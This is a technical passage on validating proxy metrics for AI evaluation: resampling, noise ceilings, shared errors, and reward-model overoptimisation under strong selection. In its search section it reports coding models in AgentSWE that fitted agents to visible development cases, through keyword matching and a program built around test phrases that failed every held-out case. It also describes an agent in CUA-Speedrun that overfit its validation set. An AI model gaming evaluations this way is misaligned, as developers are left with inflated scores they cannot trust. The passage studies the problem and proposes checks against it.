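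Hall and Miller suggest making each resample smaller than the test. If a developer draws 100 questions at a time from a test of 1,000, the noise in each resample is about three times as large, while the observed lead stays the same. A lead that is due to chance then looks more like a tie. But the developer has to choose how many items to draw, and drawing too few will also hide small real differences.

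### Resampling candidates, items or both

A developer who wants to use the proxy on future candidates and new test items needs to resample both. Resampling only the items estimates how the result would vary if the same candidates took a new test, and resampling only the candidates estimates how it would vary if new candidates took the same test.

Deutsch and colleagues tested all three methods using human ratings of automatic summaries. They randomly split the summarization systems and the source texts into two halves. They computed a 95% interval for the correlation between a metric and the human ratings from one half, then checked whether the correlation in the other half fell inside it. They did this 1,000 times on each of three data sets.

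| Resampling method | TAC 2008 | SummEval | REALSumm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texts only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

They conclude that resampling both systems and texts is best because its figures come closest to 95%. That target is too strict, because the result of a second experiment has its own error. A correct 95% interval for the underlying correlation would contain the result of a second experiment of equal size only about 83% of the time. Measured against 83%, resampling systems alone is nearly good enough. Resampling both gives intervals somewhat wider than necessary because it counts some noise twice, since each system's score already includes chance variation from its test items. Resampling only texts gives intervals that are much too narrow by either standard.

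Even so, many developers resample only the test items, since most evaluation software makes that easy. Resampling the systems too can change the interval a lot. Deutsch and colleagues resampled both systems and test items to estimate the tau of ROUGE-2, a metric that counts word pairs that a summary shares with a reference. On the 16 SummEval systems, the interval was -0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could misorder anywhere from about 8% to 55% of system pairs. On the 58 systems of TAC 2008, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

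More test items can't make up for a shortage of candidates. Deutsch and colleagues noted in 2022 that scoring more summaries should have little effect on the interval from resampling systems. A developer can decide where to spend money by running the bootstrap three ways. If resampling candidates gives a much wider interval than resampling items, the next true score should go to a new candidate.

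### Runs, prompts and studies

The scores of checkpoints from one run rise and fall together, so a developer who includes them should resample whole runs, keeping all of each run's checkpoints. Resampling checkpoints individually would treat a hundred checkpoints from three runs as a hundred independent results. With only three runs, resampling whole runs shows how little data there is, because one resample in nine consists of three copies of the same run and contains no comparison between runs. The developer should likewise resample responses by prompt, keeping all responses to the same prompt together.

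*RehearsalBench* resamples at two levels for its main scores, which come from forecasts about simulated banks. Each resample draws banks and then draws runs within each bank, with the same draws for every model. In a separate calculation for the comparison with 33 real changes, the rho of 0.92 between the 12 models' two rankings has a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92.

The upper end of that interval is the observed value. The researchers explain that rho is already near its maximum, so resampling can lower it much more than raise it. Resampling also adds noise to an already noisy ranking, which lowers the correlation further.

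The interval comes from resampling the real changes 2,000 times, keeping randomised trials from the same study together. Every resample used the same 12 models and the same benchmark ranking. The interval therefore leaves out any error in the benchmark scores, and three of the models had only one run per bank. If the models are treated as the sample instead, the usual approximation for rho gives a range of about 0.67 to 0.98.

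Removing the two changes at a US bank, out of 33 in total, lowers rho to 0.73, while removing any one model never lowers it below 0.90. The agreement therefore depends more on which real changes the researchers could find than on which models they tested. There was also only weak evidence that the models' scores on the real changes differed by more than chance (p = 0.07), and rankings can correlate highly even when the differences in score are small.

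### Comparing two proxies on the same resamples

The approximation for tau gives an interval of 0.39 to 0.90 for Proxy 1 in the running example and -0.18 to 0.70 for Proxy 2. The overlap doesn't mean the proxies are equally good, because both rank the same ten runs and an unusual draw of runs can affect both in the same way. The developer should compute the difference between the two taus on each resample and take the interval of those differences. If it excludes zero, the data favour one proxy. The same method works for a difference in selection gain.

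This paired bootstrap can miss real differences in small samples. Deutsch and colleagues tested it by comparing ROUGE-1 with a deliberately weakened version that used only a random part of each summary's words. When they compared whole systems, the bootstrap almost never detected that the weakened version was worse.

A permutation test did better. It puts both metrics on the same scale, then repeatedly swaps their scores for randomly chosen summaries and recomputes the difference in correlation. If few of the recomputed differences are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors* (2026) reports a similar result for Kendall's tau. In its simulations, the paired bootstrap was too cautious with few data points or when the two predictors shared much of their information, and a swap test detected more real differences.

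The permutation test only shows whether chance could explain the difference. To estimate how much better one proxy is than the other, a developer also needs the bootstrap interval.

### The ceiling that noise puts on agreement

Noise also lowers the measured agreement itself. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between candidates. Random error adds to the variance of each score, but if the errors in the two scores are independent, it adds nothing to their covariance on average. The correlation therefore shrinks, which statisticians call attenuation:

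$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability of proxy} \times \text{reliability of true score}}$$

If the proxy has a reliability of 0.9 and the true score has a reliability of 0.8, a real correlation of 0.9 will appear as about 0.76. Even a perfect, noise-free proxy could have a correlation of only about 0.89 ($\sqrt{0.8}$) with this true score.

The ceiling is much lower near the selection threshold. Suppose the true scores in the running example have a standard error of 3 points. Over all ten runs, real differences make up about 97% of the variance, so the ceiling is 0.98. The best four runs span only 9 points, so real differences make up just 40% of the variance among them, and the ceiling falls to 0.63. This adds to the effect of range restriction, and it gives some support to people who doubt that near-threshold agreement is worth measuring on a few noisy candidates.

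To find the ceiling, a developer can measure the true score twice, with different test items or different raters. The correlation between the two measurements estimates the reliability, and its square root is the ceiling. People often use the correlation itself as the ceiling, which is too low because both measurements contain errors.

*STRABLE* estimates this limit for Kendall's tau on a benchmark of 108 data sets. The researchers split the benchmark into two halves of 54 and found an average tau of 0.86 between the two halves' model rankings. They extrapolated that rankings from two independent benchmarks of 108 data sets would have a tau of about 0.90, and that the ranking from one such benchmark would have a tau of 0.93 with the ideal ranking from unlimited data. A proxy that reached 0.93 against this benchmark could therefore be as good as the data can show.

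In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) used the bootstrap to separate metric errors from errors in the human verdict on which of two translation systems was better. Because of errors in the human verdict, even a metric that always identified the truly better system would disagree with that verdict on about 5% of pairs. But noise explained little of the real metrics' errors. BLEU disagreed with the human verdict on 14.1% of pairs, and its error rate would still be 12.7% with perfect human labels and unlimited test data. On summaries, the same correction lowered ROUGE's error rate only from 29.6% to 29.4%.

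This happens because people and metrics tend to be unsure about the same pairs. If a metric's choice on a pair is close to random, correcting the human verdict is about as likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one as the reverse. A developer should therefore calculate the ceiling before blaming it for low agreement. Wei and Jia also found that detecting small differences in quality would take a prohibitive number of human judgments, so for some pairs nobody can tell in practice whether the proxy was right.

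### Giving partial credit for uncertain pairs

The soft pairwise accuracy of Thompson and colleagues replaces right or wrong with a comparison of confidence:

$$\text{soft accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^{h}_{ij}-p^{m}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $p^h_{ij}$ is a p-value for system $i$ being better than system $j$ according to people, and $p^m_{ij}$ is the same for the metric. Each comes from a permutation test on the individual translations. A value near 0 is strong evidence that $i$ is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that $j$ is better, and 0.5 is no evidence either way.

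If people give 0.45 and the metric gives 0.55, they rank different systems higher, but the evidence is weak in both cases. Ordinary accuracy scores the metric 0 for this pair, while soft accuracy scores it 0.90. If people give 0.02 and the metric gives 0.40, they rank the same system higher, but the metric shows only weak evidence of a difference that is clear in the human ratings, so soft accuracy gives it 0.62 instead of full credit.

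Ordinary accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 distinct scores on English–German data from 2022 with 14 translation systems, while soft accuracy gave each metric a different score. Across six data sets, soft accuracy produced an average of 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics. It also ranked the metrics more consistently when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the systems. Their significance tests varied only the translated texts and kept the systems fixed, so the 31% applies to these particular systems.

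Soft accuracy penalises a proxy for being confident about two candidates that the true score can't separate, even though selecting either one does no harm. It is a good way to compare proxies on a small set of candidates, but it doesn't measure how much a developer would gain from selecting with one.

### When both scores share the same errors

Independent errors in the two scores lower their correlation, an effect called attenuation. If both scores come from the same sample, their errors can move together and raise the correlation instead. Provenzano (2026) measured this increase in *The Noise Is the Signal*, using 262 past experiments and 69 proxies at Zalando, an online fashion retailer.

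In each experiment, the company had shown a change to randomly chosen customers and compared them with the rest. The true score was the change's effect on profit during the experiment and the following four weeks. The proxies were effects on faster measures of browsing and ordering, and combinations of them. If the customers who saw the change happened to be keener shoppers, both browsing and profit would look better even if the change did nothing. The covariance of the two observed effects across experiments is therefore the covariance of the true effects plus the covariance of the errors.

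Profit was also a very noisy true score. Its reliability was 0.104, so even a perfect proxy with independent errors would correlate with it at only about 0.32.

#### Testing on different customers

Provenzano's main test imitates how a company would choose a proxy. It splits the experiments into two halves and uses the first to score each proxy by how well its effects correlate with the effects on profit. For each proxy, it then approves the changes in the second half that show a significant improvement on that proxy, and records their average effect on profit. The held-out reward is the Spearman correlation between the proxies' scores on the first half and their results on the second.

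Provenzano found a reward of 0.562 when the approval and the profit came from the same customers, and 0.249 when they came from different customers in the same experiments. Testing on new experiments did not remove the shared errors, because the same lucky customers in each one could both trigger the approval and raise the measured profit. In a calculation where no change had any true effect, the approved changes still seemed to raise profit, by 0.83 standard errors for the median proxy. With separate customers, this false gain was practically zero.

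The same idea gives a cleaner measure of agreement. Provenzano randomly splits the customers of each experiment into halves 1 and 2 and estimates both effects on each half. If $x$ is the effect on the proxy and $y$ the effect on profit, the agreement is

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x_1,y_2)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{cov}(x_1,x_2)\operatorname{cov}(y_1,y_2)}}$$

with the numerator averaged over both directions. No customer contributes to both sides of a covariance, so the errors are independent. The denominator corrects for attenuation. The price is more noise, since each estimate uses only half of the customers. The results ran from 0.15 to 1.43, and 16 of the 69 were above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. Provenzano therefore used them only to rank the proxies.

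A language model developer can do the same with test questions by computing the proxy on one half and the true score on the other, then swapping the halves.

#### Why removing the shared error can hurt

Provenzano found that estimating the shared error and subtracting it before ranking the proxies can make the ranking worse, and illustrated this with two proxies.

| | Proxy A | Proxy B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
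| Covariance of true effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of shared errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A is the better proxy, and with unlimited experiments both the observed and the corrected covariances would rank it first. With few experiments, the observed covariances are uncertain. Subtracting the shared error doesn't change that uncertainty, but it shrinks A's lead from 0.8 to 0.2. If the lead has a standard error of 0.4, the uncorrected ranking is right about 98% of the time and the corrected one about 69%. To be right equally often, the corrected ranking needs a standard error of 0.1, which takes sixteen times as many experiments.

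The example works because the better proxy also has the larger shared error. This was broadly true at Zalando, where ranking the 69 proxies by shared error gave a similar order to ranking them by the separate-customer measure (Spearman correlation 0.69, interval 0.52 to 0.80). A proxy that varies with profit across customers tends to have a large shared error, and at Zalando such proxies also tended to respond to changes in the same way as profit.

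Provenzano then compared ways of scoring the proxies, both in a simulation with a known correct ranking and on the real held-out experiments.

| Scoring method | Shared error | Pairs of proxies ordered correctly (simulation) | Held-out reward (real data) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope corrected for noise in the proxy | Kept | 85% | 0.286 |
| Plain correlation | Kept | 82% | 0.249 |
| Slope corrected for noise and part of the shared error | Partly removed | 79% | 0.213 |
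| Slope from corrected covariance | Removed | 73% | 0.211 |
| Corrected covariance divided by the proxy's spread | Removed | 64% | 0.124 |

The simulation gave every method the exact size of the shared error, so poor estimates of it can't explain the losses. The plain correlation did well because of the shared error. When Provenzano set that error to zero in the simulation, the plain correlation's accuracy fell from 82% to 60%, while the accuracy of the two methods that fully remove the shared error barely changed.

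The real data support this pattern only when the results are taken together. No single difference from the plain correlation was statistically significant, but seven scoring methods fell in nearly the same order whether ranked by their simulated or real differences. A few experiments with unusually large effects dominated the correlations, so for the typical proxy the 262 experiments provided about as much information as ten. The proxies also overlap, since 55 of them are combinations of the same 14 measures. Among those 14 alone, the correlation between shared error and agreement was 0.50, with an interval from -0.10 to 0.90.

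In other settings, shared error could make a bad proxy look good. Customers who click more may also buy more, yet a change that adds clickbait can raise clicks and lower purchases. Clicks would then have a large shared error with purchases but still be a bad proxy, so subtracting the error would improve the ranking. Correction is also more worthwhile with many experiments or a more reliable true score.

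Keeping the shared error can therefore help a developer choose between proxies when data are scarce. But they still need to measure the two scores on separate data to estimate how much they will gain by selecting on the chosen proxy.

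## Whether agreement survives stronger selection

Every summary so far, from the scatter plot to selection gain, describes existing candidates. Developers compute these summaries because they want to use the proxy on new candidates, often with stronger selection. Someone who checked a proxy on 30 runs may use it to choose among 1,000. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 30 is about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2. The best of the 1,000 will usually lie beyond the right-hand edge of the plot, where the developer has no true scores.

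One view is that agreement mostly carries over, so a proxy that works on current candidates can be trusted on future ones. The opposing view is that selecting harder on a proxy breaks it. Which view the evidence supports depends a great deal on how the developer uses the proxy.

### Three kinds of selection pressure

| Use of the proxy | Where the candidates come from | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
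| Choosing from a fixed pool | A process that doesn't use the proxy | The winner is lucky, or a rare flawed candidate has the highest score |
| Searching against the proxy | Revisions of earlier candidates, guided by their proxy scores | Revisions raise the proxy score but not the true score |
| Training on the proxy | A model that training adjusts to raise the proxy score | The model produces responses unlike any that the developer checked |

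With a fixed pool, a developer can repeat the selection on smaller pools and see how the gain changes. Search and training change the candidates, so a table of old candidates may be of little use for judging the new ones.

### One bad program among 197

*The Little Scientist* covers both fixed pools and search. The task is to write programs that find DNA motifs, the short patterns where particular proteins bind. The proxy is a program's score on synthetic data for 15 proteins, and the true score is its average accuracy on real genomic data for 53 proteins.

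A language model wrote 197 programs independently, 83 from one prompt and 114 from another. Proxy and true score rose together through most of the range but stopped doing so at a proxy score of about 0.87, roughly the highest that any of these programs reached. The study then drew random pools of different sizes and recorded the true score of the program with the highest proxy score in each. As pool size increased, this true score rose and then levelled off for the 83 programs, but fell for the 114.

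The fall comes from a single program, which had the highest proxy score of the 114 but did badly on real data. It ranks first in every pool that contains it. A random pool of 15 contains it 13% of the time and a pool of 57 half the time, so the average can fall as pools grow even if the proxy works well for the other 113.

One program is weak evidence for a break at 0.87, and another batch from the same prompt might have contained several like it or none. For 1 such failure in 197 programs, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 0.01% to 2.8%.

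Still, the case shows why agreement over the whole population gives so little warning. With 197 candidates there are 19,306 pairs, and each program appears in only 196 of them, so misplacing one program completely lowers pairwise accuracy by at most about one percentage point. If 1 in 200 programs is misplaced like this, a pool of ten contains one about 5% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 contains at least one more than 99% of the time.

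The proxy also failed to identify the best program. Of the 197 programs, the one with the highest true score (0.876) had a proxy score of 0.802, only about half a standard deviation above its group's mean.

### Searching against the proxy

The same study ran loops in which an agent revised its program at least 15 times. The most successful loop gave the agent only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and its last attempt. The best programs from its ten runs had an average proxy score of 0.891, while the best of 15 one-shot programs would average about 0.846. On real data this advantage disappeared. The loop's best program had a true score of 0.874, against 0.876 for the best one-shot program. (This compares one maximum with another, so it is only a rough guide.)

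Agreement also depended on the stage of the search. In one run of another loop, programs from the beginning, middle and end had true scores of 0.816, 0.844 and 0.699, while the proxy score rose to the highest of any loop. Similarly, in three open-source frameworks that evolve code, programs from the middle of the runs did about as well as any others in the study. The final programs had proxy scores near 1.0, but they either had true scores of only 0.58 to 0.60 or found no motifs in real data.

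Search can also make a proxy uninformative without making the true score worse. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) benchmark AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. They wanted to run a new model on 32 of 107 tasks and predict its score on all 107. They gave a coding agent the results of six models and let it change both the choice of tasks and the prediction method. Its proxy was the validation error, calculated by fitting a method to five models, predicting the sixth, and averaging the error over all six ways of leaving one model out. The results of a seventh model stayed hidden from the agent.

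Across the 34 methods the agent tried, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the hidden seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Leaving out one model at a time is a sound test of a method fixed in advance, but the agent repeatedly used the same six models' errors to decide what to try next. The final validation error therefore showed only how well the method fitted those six models. One hidden model is too few to tell whether the error on other models would have fallen, or risen more.

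*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of searches, with 25 runs in which five coding models each tried to improve a working AI agent on five benchmarks. In each run the coding model could submit up to five versions for testing on 10 to 50 development cases. The version with the highest development score was then tested on 25 to 100 held-out cases from the same benchmark.

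The chosen versions beat the original agents by an average of 13.1 points in development and 1.8 points on held-out cases. Nine of the 25 runs improved in development but got worse on held-out cases. The average held-out gain came entirely from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, where scores rose by an average of 16 points. Scores fell by an average of 1.8 points across the other four benchmarks. If we treat the 25 runs as independent, the 95% interval for the overall held-out gain is about -3.5 to 7.1 points, which includes zero and is far below the 13.1-point gain in development.

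Luck may explain much of this gap. In 19 of the runs, the chosen version led the runner-up by at most one development case. When the researchers retested the original agents in different runs, the scores had a standard deviation of 4.5 to 20.8 points, depending on the benchmark, and 11.6 on average. If five equally good versions varied independently by that much, the best would score about 13 points above their average by chance, which is as large as the whole development gain. The variation within a run is probably smaller, since the separate runs may have differed in other ways.

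Luck is only part of the explanation, because in 14 of the 25 runs the coding models had fitted their agents to the visible cases. Two agents for office tasks used keywords to match each request with instructions for the task types in the development set. They gained 8.1 and 59.4 points in development and lost 15.2 and 15.1 on held-out cases. In a separate part of the benchmark, where models build an agent from scratch, one model wrote a program around phrases from its two development cases. The program's development score rose from 38 to 99, but it failed all six held-out cases.

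Search can also find real improvements. In one BrowseComp run, the first version scored zero on all 50 development cases because its requests lacked an authorisation header. The next version restored the header, made some other changes, and scored 46 on the held-out cases, compared with 18 for the original agent. The low proxy score had exposed a fault that affected every case, so fixing it helped on new cases too.

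### Training on a reward model

Training can apply far more pressure than choosing from a pool of responses. A common measure of this pressure is the KL divergence between the new model and the original, which is the average log of how much more likely the new model is to produce its responses than the original was. Choosing the best of $n$ responses gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If training produced a divergence of 20, a developer would have to choose from more than a billion responses per prompt to match it.

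Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model replaces human judges, and smaller reward models trained on its labels serve as proxies. The researchers then optimise a language model against a proxy and track both scores. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the proxy score almost always rises, while the true score rises for a while and then often falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Larger proxies and more training data reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it.

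For reinforcement learning, a simple curve describes the change in the gold score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, then

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the sizes of the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and returns to zero at a distance $e$ (about 2.7) times as large.

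At $d = 1$ the logarithm is zero, so the gain there is $\alpha$ whatever the value of $\beta$. Two made-up reward models with $\alpha = 1$ show what this can hide:

| Distance $d$ | Gain with $\beta = 0.3$ | Gain with $\beta = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 7.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 10.3 | 3.1 | -1.7 |

A developer who measured the gain only at a distance of 1 would think the two equally good.

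The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on preferences. With GPT-4's verdicts as the true score, the same curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

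### Similar accuracy, different outcomes

If a developer could predict overoptimisation from a table of existing responses, they would not need to train a model to discover it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether accuracy on pairs of responses is enough to predict it. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn provided the true score while the other nine served as proxies, giving 90 combinations.

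They optimised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against each proxy, both by choosing the best of several responses and by running PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. They divided the resulting improvement in the true score by the improvement from optimising on the true score itself. The ratio for choosing among responses is called the recovery.

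Accuracy agreed moderately well with this ratio. Kendall's tau was 0.66 for choosing and 0.47 for PPO, meaning that 83% and 73% of pairs were in the right order. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results, especially under PPO.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly, and the choice of summary then made little difference. Eight summaries, including Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau, nDCG and a best-of-five measure, had rank correlations with the outcome of 0.65 to 0.68 for choosing and 0.66 to 0.69 for PPO, compared with 0.64 in both cases for accuracy on two responses.

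How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on the quality of the test responses. For choosing among responses, accuracy was most predictive when the test compared middling responses with poor ones, while for PPO it was most predictive when the test compared good responses with middling ones. This supports measuring agreement near the selection threshold, but it also means the relevant part of the ranking moves upward as selection gets stronger.

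Wen and colleagues also worked out what should happen if a proxy were just the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If $f$ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true score, a response that is one point above average on the proxy is on average $f$ points above average on the true score. They computed the link between $f$ and accuracy numerically, but the arcsine conversion for normal scores gives it exactly:

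$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{f}$$

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to an $f$ of 0.65. Under this model, stronger selection always raises the expected true score, though by less than the proxy score suggests. A true score that falls as selection gets stronger therefore indicates some other kind of error.

The experiments showed both patterns. When the true score came from the reward model trained on unflipped labels, it hardly fell as the number of responses grew. When it came from the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, it fell for nearly every proxy, even though the accuracies were similar. All ten models started from the same language model and differed mainly in label noise, so a proxy that differs from human judgement in other ways may behave worse.

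Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for test designs that better predict overoptimization. They recommend pairing correct and incorrect responses that are otherwise as similar as possible, so that a reward model can't succeed by preferring, say, longer answers. They also recommend making many comparisons across a wide range of responses from a variety of models.

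The last recommendation fits part of the earlier evidence. When Wen and colleagues optimised by choosing among responses, accuracy on a mixture of responses from different models had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome. The correlation was 0.64 to 0.70 when all the responses came from a single model, even the model being optimised. Under PPO, the mixture had no clear advantage.

Kim and colleagues warn against designing a test solely to predict overoptimisation. Test designs that tracked overoptimisation extremely closely were worse at predicting some kinds of final performance. A reward model that hardly changes a language model would cause little overoptimisation, but it wouldn't be much use.

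### Little overfitting on Kaggle

There is also good evidence that a proxy can survive heavy use. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) covers over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build accurate models. Entrants could test their models repeatedly on one dataset, which determined a public ranking. The final ranking came from a separate test set that was used only once.

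Many people searched repeatedly against a proxy at the same time, but Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In a review that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, the reviewer mentioned small test sets as a possible reason for the overfitting that did occur, and asked whether entries kept their order between the two sets. A developer would want to know this because scores can drop on the second set without changing which entry wins.

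A rough calculation shows why test size matters. Suppose 1,000 equally good models each get half the questions right on average, with independent errors. On a 20-question test, the top scorer would appear about 36 percentage points better than it is. On 10,000 questions, the overestimate would be only about 1.6 points. *CUA-Speedrun* had six models in its validation set and *AgentSWE* had at most 50 development cases, so both were closer to the 20-question test.

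A large test, however, protects only against fitting the particular cases in it. Kaggle's public and final scores normally measure the same thing on the same kind of data, but most proxies in this field measure something different from the true score, such as performance on synthetic DNA instead of real DNA. Even with a million synthetic sequences, a search could find programs that work only on synthetic data.

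### Candidates that someone tunes later

A training team can also add selection pressure after choosing a corpus, by tuning the large model's settings to suit it. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether the small models' ranking of 23 data recipes holds after this tuning.

Spearman's rho between the small and large models' rankings was below 0.75 with the usual learning rates and above 0.92 with rates below 0.0001. For normally distributed scores, a rho below 0.75 means that at least 56 of the 253 pairs of recipes are in the wrong order. A developer who used the usual rates and trained large models on only the few highest-ranked recipes could get a validation loss more than 0.25 above the best available. With the lower rates, this gap was much smaller.

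They explain this by looking at a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by about

$$-\eta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 c$$

Here $a$ measures how well the step's direction suits the validation data, and $c$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward along it. With a small learning rate, the first term dominates, so the ranking depends mostly on how well each corpus matches the validation data. With a larger learning rate, the second term can reverse the order. Suppose corpus A has $a = 1$ and $c = 6$, and corpus B has $a = 0.9$ and $c = 2$. Then A lowers the loss more at a learning rate of 0.01, but B lowers it more at 0.1.

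They suggest learning rates of about 0.00001 to 0.000001 for small language models, which is 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They proved that this preserves the order only for a simplified kind of network, and they did not test models larger than 1 billion parameters. But any developer can train the small models at two learning rates and see whether the winner changes. If it does, the ranking is unlikely to hold after another team tunes its models.

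### Checks before selecting harder

For a fixed pool, the most useful check is the curve of gain against pool size. If the curve falls for the largest pools, the developer can use smaller pools or measure the true scores of a shortlist. They should also remove the candidate with the highest proxy score and redraw the curve. For Proxy 1 in the running example, the expected true score of the pick falls from 64.0 in pools of four to 61.0 with all ten runs. Without run A, it peaks at 66.7 in pools of six and falls only to 66.0 with all nine remaining runs, so run A accounts for most of the drop.

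The curve can't extend past the number of candidates that have true scores. Someone who has true scores for 30 candidates and plans to choose from 1,000 should get true scores for more candidates at the top of the new pool before relying on the proxy there.

During a search, the developer should measure agreement separately for early, middle and late candidates, and compare any drop in agreement with the range-restriction baseline. An easier check is to measure the true score of the current leader at regular intervals. In the *Little Scientist* run that ended with a true score of 0.699, three such measurements were enough to show that the later search had made the program worse.

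Each new winner and a few random candidates from the same stage need fresh true scores, since winners alone don't show what selection added. If a winner's true score is disappointing, the developer can find out why by retesting that winner in three steps.

| Test the winner again on | A fall at this step suggests |
| --- | --- |
| The same cases, with new random seeds | The winner was lucky |
| New cases of the same kind | The search fitted it to the visible cases |
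| The true score | The proxy measures the wrong thing |

The remedy depends on the step where the score falls. More repetitions reduce the effect of luck, and adding or changing test cases makes it harder to fit the visible ones. If the score falls only at the last step, more data of the same kind won't help, so the developer has to change the proxy.

A simple way to guard against choosing a setting that scored well by luck is to check the settings next to it. When Aggarwal and colleagues chose how many tasks to keep in their benchmark, they required a rank correlation of at least 0.95 at that number, and also with one more task and one fewer.

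Fresh true scores also become less reliable as a check when they are used to guide the search. If the coding agent in that project had seen the error on the seventh model after every attempt, that model would have become part of the validation set. A developer who uses true scores to guide a search therefore needs another set of data, unused until the end, to measure the winner.
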